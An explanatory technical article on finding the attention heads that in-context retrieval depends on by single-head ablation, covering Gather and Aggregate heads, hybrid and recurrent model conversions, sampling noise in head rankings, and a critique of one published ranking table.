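# Finding the attention heads a transformer needs for retrieval by ablation, and whether they stay critical when the architecture changes

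## Attention heads, retrieval from the prompt, and the two questions

Large language models often have to find something in their prompt and repeat it, such as a phone number from three paragraphs back, the price beside a product, or the letter in front of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Researchers call this in-context retrieval. Most language models are transformers, a neural-network design in which attention heads carry information from one place in the text to another. Even a small model has hundreds of heads. Llama-3.2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model from Meta, has 512. To find out which heads retrieval depends on, researchers switch them off one at a time, which is called ablation or knockout, and rank them by how far accuracy falls.

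The ranking is useful because many engineers now build models that replace most of the attention with more efficient layers. An engineer who can keep only ten of 512 heads wants to know which ten to keep, and whether the heads that mattered in the old model still matter in the new one.

### What an attention head computes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It holds a vector of numbers for each token position and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A transformer layer has an attention part, which mixes information across positions, and a feed-forward part (the MLP), which works on each position separately. Each part takes the vectors as input and adds its output to them, so the vector at any point is the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything the layers have added since. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues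 call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

They also point out that the heads of one layer work independently. Programmers usually join the heads' results end to end and multiply by one large matrix, but cutting that matrix into blocks gives the same answer as a plain sum with one term per head. This is what makes it meaningful to knock out a single head: the experimenter deletes one term. (Every later layer then reads a slightly different sum, so the damage need not stay where it started.)

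Inside a head, three learned matrices turn the vector $x_j$ at each position into a query $q_j=W_Qx_j$, a key $k_j=W_Kx_j$ and a value $v_j=W_Vx_j$. To compute its output at position $i$, the head compares the query there with the keys at all positions up to $i$ and takes a weighted average of the values:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},\qquad \text{output}_i=W_O\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

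Here $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and $W_O$ maps the average back to the size of the residual stream. The exponential and the division make up the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to one.

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) includes a small test that illustrates the formula. The prompt is an instruction to memorize a dictionary of four pairs (present:50, institute:0, scallops:84 and neuropsychiatry:67), followed by "The value of the key 'scallops' is". The next token should be 84. Researchers like this kind of test, which they call key-value retrieval, because the pairings are arbitrary, so knowledge of the world doesn't help.

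A head that does the lookup from the last position needs sharp attention to retrieve the number well. Its query has to encode "scallops", and the key at the token 84 has to encode that this number belongs to scallops. Suppose their match gives 84 a score 5 points above each of the other three numbers, and ignore all other tokens. The weight on 84 is then $e^5/(e^5+3)$, or about 0.98, and the head passes on an almost clean copy. With a lead of only 1 point, the weight is 0.48, and more than half of what the head passes on comes from the wrong entries.

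Retrieval also needs an earlier component to add information about the preceding word to the token 84, which does not contain it by itself. Bick and colleagues describe two roles, a Gather head that collects each entry into one token and a later Aggregate head that picks the right entry.

The best-studied case of heads working together in this way is the induction head, which continues an earlier pattern by predicting [B] after [A][B] … [A]. A head in an earlier layer copies into each token some information about the token before it. When A appears again, the induction head matches its query against this information, attends to the B that followed A last time, and raises B's probability. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define induction heads by their behavior on a repeated random sequence of tokens. The head must attend to the token that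 came next the first time, and its output must make that token more likely. They argue that such heads may account for most of a model's ability to predict better as the context grows. They have strong causal evidence for this in small models without MLPs, including knockouts, but their evidence for large models is correlational. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the mechanism in larger models as more complex but the same in principle.

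The number of heads that learn to copy depends on what else the model contains. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models with an extra component built to copy tokens from the context. On one test, these models had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models of the same size, and they copied better. They were trained with the extra component, so the result doesn't directly show what happens when a trained model is altered. But it is a reason not to assume that every architecture will have the same copying heads in the same place.

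### Layers with a fixed-size memory

Attention takes a lot of memory and computation on long texts. During generation, the model keeps the keys and values of every past token in the KV cache, which grows with each token. The number of comparisons needed to read a prompt grows with the square of its length. A recurrent layer avoids both problems by compressing the past into a state of fixed size.

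One family, linear attention, gets there by a small change to the formula above. Replace $\exp(q\cdot k)$ with a product $\varphi(q)\cdot\varphi(k)$, for some function $\varphi$. The query now factors out of the sum over past tokens, and the layer can accumulate the rest as it reads. In the notation of Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, lightly rearranged:

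$$S_i=S_{i-1}+v_i\,\varphi(k_i)^{\top},\qquad z_i=z_{i-1}+\varphi(k_i),\qquad y_i=\frac{S_i\,\varphi(q_i)}{z_i\cdot\varphi(q_i)}$$

Such a head stores only the matrix $S$ and the vector $z$, however many tokens it has processed. State-space models (SSMs) such as Mamba-2 come from the theory of dynamical systems, but they also keep a state of fixed size. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, write the update as $h_t=A_th_{t-1}+B_tx_t$ and the output as $y_t=C_th_t+D_tx_t$, where $h_t$ is the state.

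The saving is large. *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026) calculates it for Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 8 attention layers and 24 linear-attention layers. The attention layers' cache stores 16,384 numbers per token, while the recurrent state holds about 12.6 million numbers regardless of text length, so the two are equal in size at roughly 768 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, the cache is about 130 times as large as the recurrent state, even though only a quarter of the layers use attention.

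The layer loses exact recall as a result. Reading the state with a query returns every stored value, each multiplied by the overlap between its key and the query. If all the stored keys are at right angles to one another, only the matching value comes back. But a 128-dimensional space has room for only 128 such directions, and beyond that the entries interfere with one another. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training, puts the capacity of a typical 128-by-128 state at about 128 associations per head. The dictionary also comes before the question, so the layer has to write its summary before anything in the text marks scallops as the entry that counts. An attention head can go back to the original tokens. Newer recurrent layers such as Gated DeltaNet have better rules for what to overwrite, but as Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) write in *The Evolution of Attention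 in Large Language Models*, individual past tokens are "no longer directly retrievable".

Experiments support this. Bick and colleagues' 2025 paper cites two earlier findings. Jelassi and colleagues found, in theory and in practice, that SSMs have difficulty copying precisely, and Arora and colleagues traced most of the gap between attention and one family of attention-free models to associative recall. In their 2026 paper, Bick and colleagues replaced all 512 attention heads of Llama-3.2-1B with recurrent ones and retrained the model. Its accuracy on key-value retrieval was 13.2%, compared with 99.3% for the original, but its average score on six benchmarks of factual knowledge and common sense was very slightly higher.

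Recurrent layers can also do some retrieval, however. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) edited the memory of recurrent layers that come after a model's last attention layer, writing in a different fact. In some models, this multiplied the odds of the answer that fitted the new fact by 1.3 to 2.7. The effect is modest, but no later attention layer could have done the retrieval.

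### Hybrids and conversions

Hybrid models, which are meant to use attention for recall and recurrent layers to reduce the compute needed for everything else, are now common. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) studies two current families: Qwen3.5, with three linear-attention layers for each attention layer, and Granite 4.0, with four attention layers out of 40. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from July 2026, has 69 linear-attention layers and 24 full-attention layers by SemiAnalysis's count. Other designs mix the two within a layer, with some heads using attention and others using recurrence.

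Hybrids are not always the better choice. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model for code completion inside an editor, found every hybrid its developers benchmarked to be substantially slower than pure attention on short inputs, where the cache is tiny and updating the state takes longer than attending. Hybrids also have a theoretical limit, which Ye and colleagues show with a task of $L$ chained lookups, each using the result of the one before. A transformer with $L+1$ attention layers can do the task at modest size, but a hybrid with $L-1$ attention layers cannot, even with $2^{3L^2}$ linear-attention layers after each of them. A pure transformer with $L$ layers also fails, so the theorem shows that recurrent layers cannot make up for the missing attention layers, not that they do harm. The task is artificial, and Ye and colleagues leave open how far the result carries over to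 practice.

So some attention has to stay, and *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) treats choosing which attention layers to keep, under a fixed budget, as the central problem. Developers who train a hybrid from scratch usually choose a regular pattern in advance, such as attention in every fourth layer. Those who start from a trained transformer can examine it before choosing.

Engineers usually convert a trained transformer by distillation. They build a new model (the student), copy over whatever parts of the old model (the teacher) still fit, and train the student to reproduce the teacher's behavior. Bick and colleagues first train the new recurrent parts to imitate the outputs of the teacher's layers, then train the whole student to match the teacher's next-token predictions.

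### Two questions, and three senses of "critical"

The two questions are which heads retrieval depends on and whether the same heads still matter after the architecture changes. Ranking the original transformer's heads by ablation provides evidence on the first question but cannot settle the second, because the student model trains for billions more tokens with different components around the heads it kept, and that training may change which parts of the model perform retrieval.

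The claim that "the same heads still matter" can be about necessity, rank or sufficiency. Necessity means that removing one of these heads from the new model still hurts performance. Rank means that the heads keep their order of importance, so the head that matters most for retrieval in the teacher also matters most in the student. Sufficiency means that keeping the selected heads, and no other attention, is enough to preserve performance. A study can support one of these claims without supporting the others.

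The 2026 experiment by Bick and colleagues shows that a set of heads can be sufficient for retrieval even when some of its heads are not individually necessary. They kept the 20 top-ranked heads of Llama-3.2-1B and replaced the other 492. On a group of retrieval-heavy tests, the student's mean score was 95.8% of the teacher's, which is good evidence that the 20 heads are sufficient. They then knocked out the student's heads one by one. For 11 of the 20, this brought accuracy on key-value retrieval below 70%, the study's threshold for a critical head, so about half the set was necessary by that measure.

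The ranking of the heads carries over less well. The teacher's most important head, in layer 9, is still critical in the student but ranks sixth among the heads that were kept. The teacher's second most important head was in layer 4, and removing either of the two heads kept from that layer leaves the student at about 80%. That is still a loss of nearly 20 points, so whether these heads count as critical depends on the threshold. Removing a head in layer 8 now does the most damage, reducing accuracy to 0.1%, and removing one of the new recurrent heads, in layer 9, reduces it to 1.6%. Nobody selected that recurrent head for retrieval, and it could not have appeared in any ranking of the teacher's heads.

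A set of heads can be sufficient for retrieval even if a different set would have done equally well, and testing only the chosen set will not show this. Heads can also be necessary without being sufficient. When Zeng and colleagues removed only the earliest linear-attention layer from each of their hybrids and left all the attention in place, retrieval accuracy fell to 5% or less.

All three claims are easiest to test in a conversion, where a head in the student can be traced to a head in the teacher. A hybrid trained from scratch has no teacher, so there is no earlier ranking of heads to preserve. Researchers can instead test whether the attention heads again perform retrieval, and how few of them are involved.

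## Knocking out one head at a time

Ranking heads by ablation requires a retrieval test the model usually passes and a way to switch off one head without changing the others. Bick and colleagues describe their procedure in an appendix to the 2025 paper, and their 2026 conversion of Llama-3.2-1B starts from the same kind of ranking.

### From dictionaries to a ranking

The experimenters generate random dictionaries in the format of the scallops example. For the rankings, each dictionary has 20 pairs, and they measure each head's effect on 1,000 prompts.

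The model doesn't have to write anything. The experimenters append each value in the dictionary to the prompt in turn, compute the log-probability that the model assigns to the resulting text, and count the value with the highest log-probability as the model's answer. The prompt is the same for every candidate, so its own probability cancels out. If $x$ is the prompt and $V$ the set of values in its dictionary, the answer is

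$$\hat v(x)=\arg\max_{v\in V}\ \log p(v\mid x)$$

Bick and colleagues call this answer scoring. With 20 pairs, random guessing would be right about 5% of the time.

The experimenter next puts a multiplier $\xi_h$, normally 1, in front of each head's term in the layer's output, and knocks out a head by setting its multiplier to 0. (Bick and colleagues get the same effect by zeroing the head's part of the output matrix $W_O$. Other researchers replace the head's output with something other than zero, such as its average.) The experimenter runs the test without the head, records the accuracy, and restores the head before moving on to the next one. At the end, they sort the heads by the model's accuracy without each one, lowest first.

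The 2026 paper by Bick and colleagues calls the resulting measure the retrieval importance score. In symbols,

$$I_h=\mathrm{Acc}(\text{all }\xi=1)-\mathrm{Acc}(\xi_h=0),\qquad \mathrm{Acc}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\hat v(x_n)=v_n\big]$$

where $v_n$ is the correct value for prompt $x_n$ and $N$ is the number of prompts. A positive score means that the model did worse without the head, and a negative score means that it did better. The accuracy of the intact model is the same for all its heads, so sorting by the accuracy that remains gives the same order as sorting by the score. The 2025 tables give the remaining accuracy.

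Accuracy is a coarse measure of a head's importance. Suppose the intact model gives the correct value, 84, a log-probability of −0.9 and the next most likely value, 50, a log-probability of −2.3. If removing a head changes these to −1.5 and −1.6, the margin shrinks from 1.4 to 0.1, but the model still answers 84, so the prompt adds nothing to the head's score. A slightly larger shift would have counted as a complete failure. A head can therefore help on every prompt and still score close to zero if the model's margins are large enough.

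The scores also overlap, so they can't be read as shares of a total. In Llama-3.2-3B, a three-billion-parameter transformer, accuracy without the fiftieth-ranked head is 74.8%, which is probably close to the intact model's accuracy. Measured from that baseline, the drops for the top five heads add up to about 130 points, though accuracy can fall by only about 75. This is expected of heads that work in sequence. Removing either a Gather head or the Aggregate head that depends on it breaks the lookup, so the same failures count toward both heads' scores.

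Testing heads one at a time keeps the work manageable. Llama-3.2-3B has 672 heads (28 layers of 24), so ranking them takes 672,000 prompts. Testing all 225,456 pairs of heads the same way would take about 225 million prompts.

### Knockouts in translation models

The method predates the interest in retrieval. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, used the same multipliers to zero single heads in an English-to-French translation model and measured the effect on BLEU, a score that compares a translation with a human reference. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the part of the model that processes the English sentence, only 8 changed the score by a statistically significant amount when removed, and 4 of those removals raised it. The largest loss from removing any one head was about half a point, from a starting score of 36.05.

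They also tested whether the same heads stay important on a different test set. They repeated the knockouts on text from another domain, both for the translation model and for BERT, an early language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For each model, the effects of removing a head on the two test sets had a correlation above 0.5. This is a clear relationship, but many heads could still rank differently in importance on the two sets.

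For removing many heads, Michel and colleagues preferred to score each head by the average absolute value of the derivative of the model's loss with respect to $\xi_h$. One forward and one backward pass over the data gives this score for all heads at once. Pruning heads in order of this score was faster than using the single-knockout results and preserved more of the model's performance. So the heads that cause the least damage when removed one at a time are not necessarily the best ones to remove together.

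Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, also pruned translation models, but they used training to select the heads to remove. They attached a gate to each head and added a penalty that favors closing gates. In an English-to-Russian model, removing 38 of 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU by 0.15. The heads with a specialized, often linguistically recognizable role were removed last.

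Michel and colleagues found that removing a single head from their translation model usually did little harm, but they could prune only about 20% of the heads together before the translations got noticeably worse. A key-value test is meant to find a narrow skill that does fail when a single head is removed.

### Steep and flat rankings

Bick and colleagues published the 50 highest-ranked heads for each of several models. Besides Llama-3.2-3B, these include Llamba-3B and Llamba-8B, which use recurrent Mamba-2 layers in place of attention. Llamba-8B was distilled from the transformer Llama-3.1-8B. Zamba2-2.7B and Zamba2-7B are hybrids made mostly of Mamba-2 layers. Each has two attention blocks, whose weights it reuses at several depths. For Zamba2, Bick and colleagues knocked out only attention heads, so a recurrent head that mattered for retrieval would not appear in the list.

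The table shows how accurate each model remained, in percent, after losing the head at a given rank.

| Model | Type | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 5 | Rank 10 | Rank 20 | Rank 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | transformer | 38.1 | 40.5 | 58.9 | 65.5 | 69.3 | 74.8 |
| Zamba2-2.7B | hybrid | 8.8 | 19.9 | 38.0 | 47.2 | 51.4 | 55.5 |
| Zamba2-7B | hybrid | 13.9 | 13.9 | 17.6 | 26.6 | 43.0 | 50.0 |
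| Llamba-3B | recurrent | 21.4 | 22.0 | 31.7 | 33.3 | 35.2 | 36.4 |
| Llamba-8B | recurrent | 38.2 | 44.6 | 47.1 | 48.7 | 50.1 | 51.1 |

In the transformer, Llama-3.2-3B, removing either head 7 of layer 14 or head 1 of layer 12 cuts accuracy by about half, and the drop gets smaller further down the ranking. Nine of the top ten heads are in layers 9 to 15, around the middle of the model. The top head matters even more in Zamba2-2.7B, where removing one head at layer 6 reduces accuracy almost to chance.

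In Llamba-8B, removing one head in layer 17 has a distinctly larger effect than removing any other, and the effects of removing the rest are nearly equal. Bick and colleagues take this as a sign of redundancy. In their view, recurrent heads are individually weaker at retrieval, so the model spreads retrieval over many of them and none is indispensable.

Comparing the drops in percentage points exaggerates the contrast, however, because the recurrent models start from lower accuracy. If we again use the result for the fiftieth-ranked head as the intact model's accuracy, removing the top head eliminates 49% of Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy, 41% of Llamba-3B's and 25% of Llamba-8B's. The smaller recurrent model therefore depends on its top head almost as much as the transformer does. A fairer test would choose a dictionary size for each model so that the intact model gets, say, 80% right, and rank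 the heads at that size.

The list for Zamba2-7B needs caution for a different reason. Its 50 entries come from only nine sets of head weights, because the model reuses the same weights at several depths. Bick and colleagues write that they disabled one use at a time, and that the uses of a shared head behave similarly. But removing head 28 of one shared block leaves accuracy at exactly 13.9% at layers 11, 23, 35 and 47, and for each of six other heads in that block, accuracy is also identical across those four layers. Separate knockouts would be unlikely to agree this closely for seven heads. More likely, zeroing the shared weights disabled the head at several depths at once. If so, the 13.9% isn't comparable with the effect of removing an ordinary head from one layer.

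Zamba2-2.7B has no such pattern. Removing head 0 of a shared block leaves retrieval at 8.8% at layer 6, 32.8% at layer 30 and 54.9% at layer 18. How much the same weights matter evidently depends on depth, and can range from vital to close to irrelevant.

### The column for Llama-3.1-8B

Bick and colleagues also list heads for Llama-3.1-8B, the model they study most closely in the rest of the paper, but those heads probably belong to another model.

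Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each layer, numbered 0 to 31. None of the 50 entries has a head number above 23. If the important heads were scattered evenly over the 32 numbers, the chance of this would be less than one in a million.

The list also conflicts with the paper's text. Bick and colleagues cite the table as evidence that Llama-3.1-8B relies on heads 24 and 27 in layer 17 (L17H24 and L17H27), but the column contains no heads from that layer. In a separate experiment, also with 20 pairs, they found that the intact model gets 85.6% right, and that its accuracy falls to 62% without L17H24 and to 76% without L16H22. Those results would put L17H24 and L16H22 at about sixth and twelfth place in the column, but neither is there. The last 30 entries have accuracies above 85.6%, up to 90.5%, so taken literally, removing most of the "most significant" heads would improve the model's accuracy.

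The best candidate for the true source is Llama-3.2-3B, which does have 24 heads per layer. The column shares 14 of its 50 heads with the one for Llama-3.2-3B, whereas two unrelated lists drawn from 672 heads would share about four. The six top-ranked heads of Llama-3.2-3B are all among this column's first eleven entries. The accuracies differ, though. Removing head 8 of layer 8 leaves 49.4% accuracy in one column and 68.5% in the other. That could happen if someone tested Llama-3.2-3B twice with different settings, or tested a closely related model, and pasted one result under the wrong name. Two versions of the paper have the same numbers in this column. The list for Llamba-3B also contains head 19 of layer 13 twice, the second time out of order, which suggests that somebody assembled the table partly by hand.

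The column isn't a reliable ranking of Llama-3.1-8B's heads unless a rerun confirms it. This doesn't affect the main result in the abstract of Bick and colleagues' proceedings paper, which comes from knockouts in a pruned version of that model, not from this table. But their experiments that remove the top-ranked heads of Llama-3.1-8B in groups do depend on a ranking, and the public code should reveal which one they used.

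If the column does come from a second test of Llama-3.2-3B, the two rankings of that model would have the same heads near the top but only 14 of 50 in common.

### How much of the order is luck

Some reshuffling would occur even if nothing about the test changed, because 1,000 prompts are a sample. When a model's true accuracy is $p$ and each prompt is an independent draw, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

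$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{1000}}\approx 0.016$$

for $p$ near one half. That is 1.6 percentage points, or about 16 prompts. In the list for Llamba-8B, the accuracies from rank 20 to rank 50 run from 50.1% to 51.1%, a spread of 10 prompts. The whole lower part of the ranking fits inside a single standard error.

The top head in Llamba-8B's ranking is important, but much of the order further down could be noise. Suppose that nearly all of the model's 1,024 heads made no difference and that each head was tested on its own fresh set of prompts. The measured accuracies would still scatter around the intact model's accuracy with a standard error of 1.6 points, and sorting would put the heads with the lowest scores first. In a normal distribution, the 20th lowest of 1,024 values lies about 2.06 standard errors below the mean and the 50th lowest about 1.66, so chance alone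 would separate these two ranks by roughly 0.6 points. The actual difference is 1.0. Chance would separate the first and 50th heads by about 2.5 points, but the actual gap is 12.9.

The comparison becomes sharper if every head faces the same prompts, which is the natural way to run the experiment. (Bick and colleagues don't state whether they did so.) Some prompts are easy and some are hard, whichever head is missing. With fresh prompts for each head, one head may look important because it drew a hard set. With shared prompts, that source of error drops out, and only the prompts on which two knockouts give different outcomes matter. Let $b$ be the number of prompts that the model gets right without head A but wrong without head B, and $c$ the number for which the reverse is true. Then

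$$\text{difference}=\frac{b-c}{N},\qquad \text{standard error}\approx\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{N}$$

With separate prompts, the standard error of a difference between two accuracies near one half is about 2.2 points. If both knockouts are run on the same prompts and give different results on 40 of them, the standard error is only 0.6 points. A difference of 1.0 point between rank 20 and rank 50 would be 1.6 standard errors, which is only suggestive. If the results differ on only 20 prompts, the same difference would be 2.2 standard errors. The published accuracies don't include $b$ and $c$, so a reader can't tell which case applies. Michel and colleagues did use a paired test in their translation experiments, comparing the two versions of the model on the same resampled sentences.

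Even a paired comparison can't establish the exact order of the heads. In Llamba-8B, the heads ranked 20th and 21st differ by one prompt in 1,000, which is too small a difference for any test to separate them.

A "top 20" therefore includes some heads that clearly belong and others that are there partly by chance, even in a model with a steep ranking. In Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy is 69.3% after knocking out the twentieth head and 69.6% after knocking out the twenty-first. If each head were tested on its own prompts, two standard errors would be about 4.1 points, and every head from rank 10 to rank 39 is within that distance of the twentieth. Nine heads would clearly be in the set, and the other eleven would be partly a chance selection from about thirty candidates. Testing all heads on the same prompts would reduce the number of uncertain ranks, but not to zero.

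This matters more for comparing two lists than for choosing which heads to keep. An engineer who wants to keep 20 heads may lose little by taking the twenty-third instead of the nineteenth, since the two scored about the same on the test. But heads near the cutoff will move on and off a list even if the model hasn't changed, so counting the heads that two lists share, such as a teacher's and its student's, will make the rankings look less stable than they are.

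Sorting also inflates the scores of the selected heads. A head that reaches the top 20 partly by chance, because of the prompts used, will usually look less important on a new set of prompts. The usual remedy is to choose the heads on one set and measure their effect on another. Michel and colleagues did this when they picked the best head in each layer on validation data and reported the result on a separate test set.

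### How the ranking depends on the test

More prompts would reduce the sampling error, but they wouldn't show whether another retrieval test would produce the same ranking of heads. Bick and colleagues describe several choices that affect the result, including some that seem trivial.

One test compared the intact Llama-3.1-8B with versions lacking either L16H22, a Gather head, or L17H24, an Aggregate head, across 55 dictionary sizes with 1,000 prompts each. With 20 pairs in the dictionary, removing the Gather head lowers the score by about 10 points and removing the Aggregate head lowers it by about 24. The damage from removing the Aggregate head grows with dictionary size. This makes sense, since a longer list has more wrong entries to rule out. A ranking of heads made with short dictionaries may therefore understate how much such a head matters for long documents.

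A single space at the end of the prompt can obscure the effects of individual heads. Bick and colleagues compared prompts ending in "is" with and without a trailing space. Without the space, the scored text runs the words together, as in "is84", which rarely happens in ordinary prose, although the dictionary itself does contain "scallops:84". The effects of single heads showed up clearly in this version with only 20 to 30 pairs, while the version with the space needed much longer dictionaries to produce similar effects. They therefore made the published rankings without the space.

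Their hypothesis is that the model uses a few dedicated heads when the prompt ends cleanly at the end of a token, and spreads the task over more heads when a space follows. They don't test this against the simpler explanation that the odd format makes the task harder. A model that is already closer to failing will make more mistakes when it loses a head, even if it uses the same heads in the same proportions. One could separate these explanations by adjusting the dictionary lengths until the intact model does equally badly on both versions, then comparing the lists of most important heads. If only difficulty matters, the same heads should top both lists.

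Instead of answer scoring, experimenters can use generation, in which they let the model continue the prompt for ten tokens and check whether the correct value appears. This is closer to how people use language models, and it can reveal when the model invents a value that isn't in the dictionary, which answer scoring rules out. Bick and colleagues report that the heads responsible for these invented values are different from those responsible for correct retrieval. They contrast this with earlier work by Wu and colleagues, who used generation alone and concluded that retrieval heads may be responsible for hallucinations. On this account, ranking heads by generation mixes the ability to find the value with the ability to stay on task. Answer scoring isolates the first ability, but it ignores heads that a chatbot would need to give a sensible reply.

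A different kind of task can change the list completely. Bick and colleagues tested a pruned version of Llamba-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that the model answers by letter. The heads it needed were head 10 of layer 16 and heads 3 and 9 of layer 17. None of these is among the 50 highest-ranked heads for key-value retrieval in the full model. The pruning may explain part of the mismatch, since the full model has later layers that could make up for a missing head.

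Results agree more when the tests are similar. *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* (2026) built eight tasks that involve extracting a fact from the annual reports US companies file with the securities regulator, and ran them on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, the researchers ranked the heads by an attention-based score, removed the top group and measured accuracy on all eight tasks. Within a model, removing the heads chosen for one task broadly damaged performance on the others. This suggests that related retrieval tasks rely on a common pool of heads, though this method doesn't directly validate a ranking from single knockouts. The agreement mostly disappeared across models. After adjusting for the number of heads removed, the damage from removing a task's heads in one model explained only 2% to 15% of the variation in another.

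## Knocking out groups of heads and pruning the model

Knocking out heads one at a time doesn't show how they work together. Bick and colleagues (2025) studied this by pruning one model until its exam score depended on two heads, and by removing the top-ranked heads of several complete models in groups of ten.

### Two heads and a multiple-choice question

Their example is an MMLU question asking for the central node of 802.11 wireless operations. The prompt lists four options on separate lines (A. WPA, B. Access Point, C. WAP, D. Access Port) and ends with the line "Answer:". The model should predict B.

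In Llama-3.1-8B, the Gather head is head 22 of layer 16, or L16H22. At the newline character that ends each option, this head attends to the tokens of that option and adds what it collects to the newline's vector. The four newlines then hold four summaries, $s_1$ to $s_4$, each with a letter and some of the option's meaning. The Aggregate head, L17H24, works one layer later, at the last position of the prompt. It attends mainly to the newlines, so its output there is roughly

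$$W_O\sum_{k=1}^{4}\alpha_k\,W_V\,s_k$$

with the largest weight on $s_2$. That brings the letter B to the position where the model makes its prediction. In their 2026 paper, Bick and colleagues describe dictionary lookup in the same terms. The newline after an entry holds a summary of its key and value, and the Aggregate head picks out the newline whose key matches the question.

Neither head is much use without the other. A newline contains nothing that could identify an option, so the Aggregate head relies on the summaries that the Gather head puts there, and those summaries stay at the newlines unless the Aggregate head moves them. Both heads also depend on the first 16 layers, which must supply the knowledge of wireless networks that makes option B a better match than option C.

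Lieberum and colleagues found both roles in 2023 in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter transformer, and called the heads "Content Gatherer" and "Correct Letter" heads. Bick and colleagues chose a broader name for the Correct Letter heads because removing L17H24 also hurts dictionary lookup, where there is no letter to choose. The real attention patterns are less tidy than this description, since both heads also put some weight on irrelevant tokens, especially "attention sinks", which draw attention regardless of their content.

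### Cutting layers until the score collapses

To find these heads, Bick and colleagues started by deleting whole layers from Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so they could delete the last layer and send the stream straight to the model's output. They worked backward from the last layer, testing the model after each deletion. The average score on six tests of factual knowledge and common sense declined steadily. The MMLU score barely changed until they deleted one particular layer, and then it collapsed.

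The smallest model that still did well had 18 of the original 32 layers, numbered 0 to 17, and about 4 billion parameters. Bick and colleagues then removed its layers one at a time, restoring each before removing the next. Only layers 16 and 17 were critical for MMLU but not for the knowledge tests. The result for layer 17 was inevitable because they had stopped pruning at the point where losing one more layer would ruin the score, so the new finding was that layer 16 also mattered.

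Next they zeroed individual heads in these two layers and noted which ones MMLU accuracy depended on. Finally they switched off all the other heads in both layers and tested the model with the remaining heads all on, on one at a time, and all off. They repeated the procedure on Llamba-8B and on Falcon-Mamba-7B, a recurrent model that uses the older Mamba-1 layer. The table gives MMLU accuracy in percent. Guessing would score 25%.

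| Pruned model | Gather and Aggregate | Aggregate only | Gather only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Llamba-8B | 58.9 | 42.2 | 38.0 | 29.8 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 52.3 | 35.9 | 39.4 | 25.0 |

In Llama, keeping one head in each of the two layers is enough for a score close to the complete model's 68.1%, and removing either head reduces the score to chance. The paper's abstract describes this result as disabling a single head, which is accurate, but the other 62 heads in the two layers were also off. One of them was L17H27, which Bick and colleagues elsewhere identify as another Aggregate head. The table can't show whether the score would have fallen less with L17H27 on.

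The recurrent models need more heads and fail less completely when those are removed. Llamba-8B kept one Gather head and two Aggregate heads, and Falcon-Mamba kept four of the 8,192 channels in each layer, though Mamba-1's channels are much smaller than attention heads. Bick and colleagues write that removing either role drops all three models to near-random accuracy. But Llamba-8B still scores 42.2% without its Gather head and 38.0% without its Aggregate heads, so some information about the right letter must reach the output by another route.

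They also point out that the scores on the knowledge tests barely change, averaging between 39.1% and 39.2% in all four Llama configurations. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because guessing would average about 33% (four of the six tests offer four options and two offer two). Pruning the model had already destroyed most of its ability on these tests, so a further knockout could hardly lower the scores.

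Bick and colleagues conclude from the gap between 66% and 39% that MMLU mainly tests retrieval and requires little knowledge. But a model that picks the right letter for two-thirds of the questions in a 57-subject exam must still have a good deal of knowledge. The knowledge tests compare the probabilities of complete answer texts. Removing the 14 layers may have weakened the model's ability to turn its knowledge into good probabilities for whole phrases, while leaving it able to pick a single letter.

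### Restricting what the two heads can see

A head might help for a reason other than the one its attention pattern suggests. The Aggregate head, for instance, could be picking up useful information from the question while its weights on the newlines contribute little. Bick and colleagues tested this in the pruned models with masks that let each Gather head move information only within an answer option, to its final token, and let each Aggregate head read only those final tokens. The same test works for recurrent layers because their output is also a weighted sum over earlier positions, even though the layer never computes the weights explicitly.

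All three models kept their MMLU accuracy under the masking, so the proposed route is sufficient for the last two layers' part of the task. This is better evidence for the mechanism than the attention patterns alone, and it's the best evidence that recurrent models use the same two steps. The recurrent models' patterns are less clear because their Gather heads also attend across the boundaries between options, and their Aggregate heads also attend to the tokens next to the summaries. The masking removed this extra attention without lowering the score, so the models can answer without it.

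However, the experiment tested sufficiency with layers 0 to 15 intact, including all 512 of their heads in Llama. It doesn't show that a model with only two attention heads could pass the test.

### The same heads in the complete model

The same two heads seem much less essential in the complete Llama-3.1-8B. With 20-pair dictionaries, removing L16H22 lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 76%, and removing L17H24 instead lowered it to 62%.

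These drops aren't directly comparable with the fall from 66% to 25%, because both the model and the test are different. To tell how much of the pruned model's fragility comes from the test and how much from the pruning, we would also need the complete model's MMLU score with one of the heads removed, and the pruned model's score on key-value retrieval.

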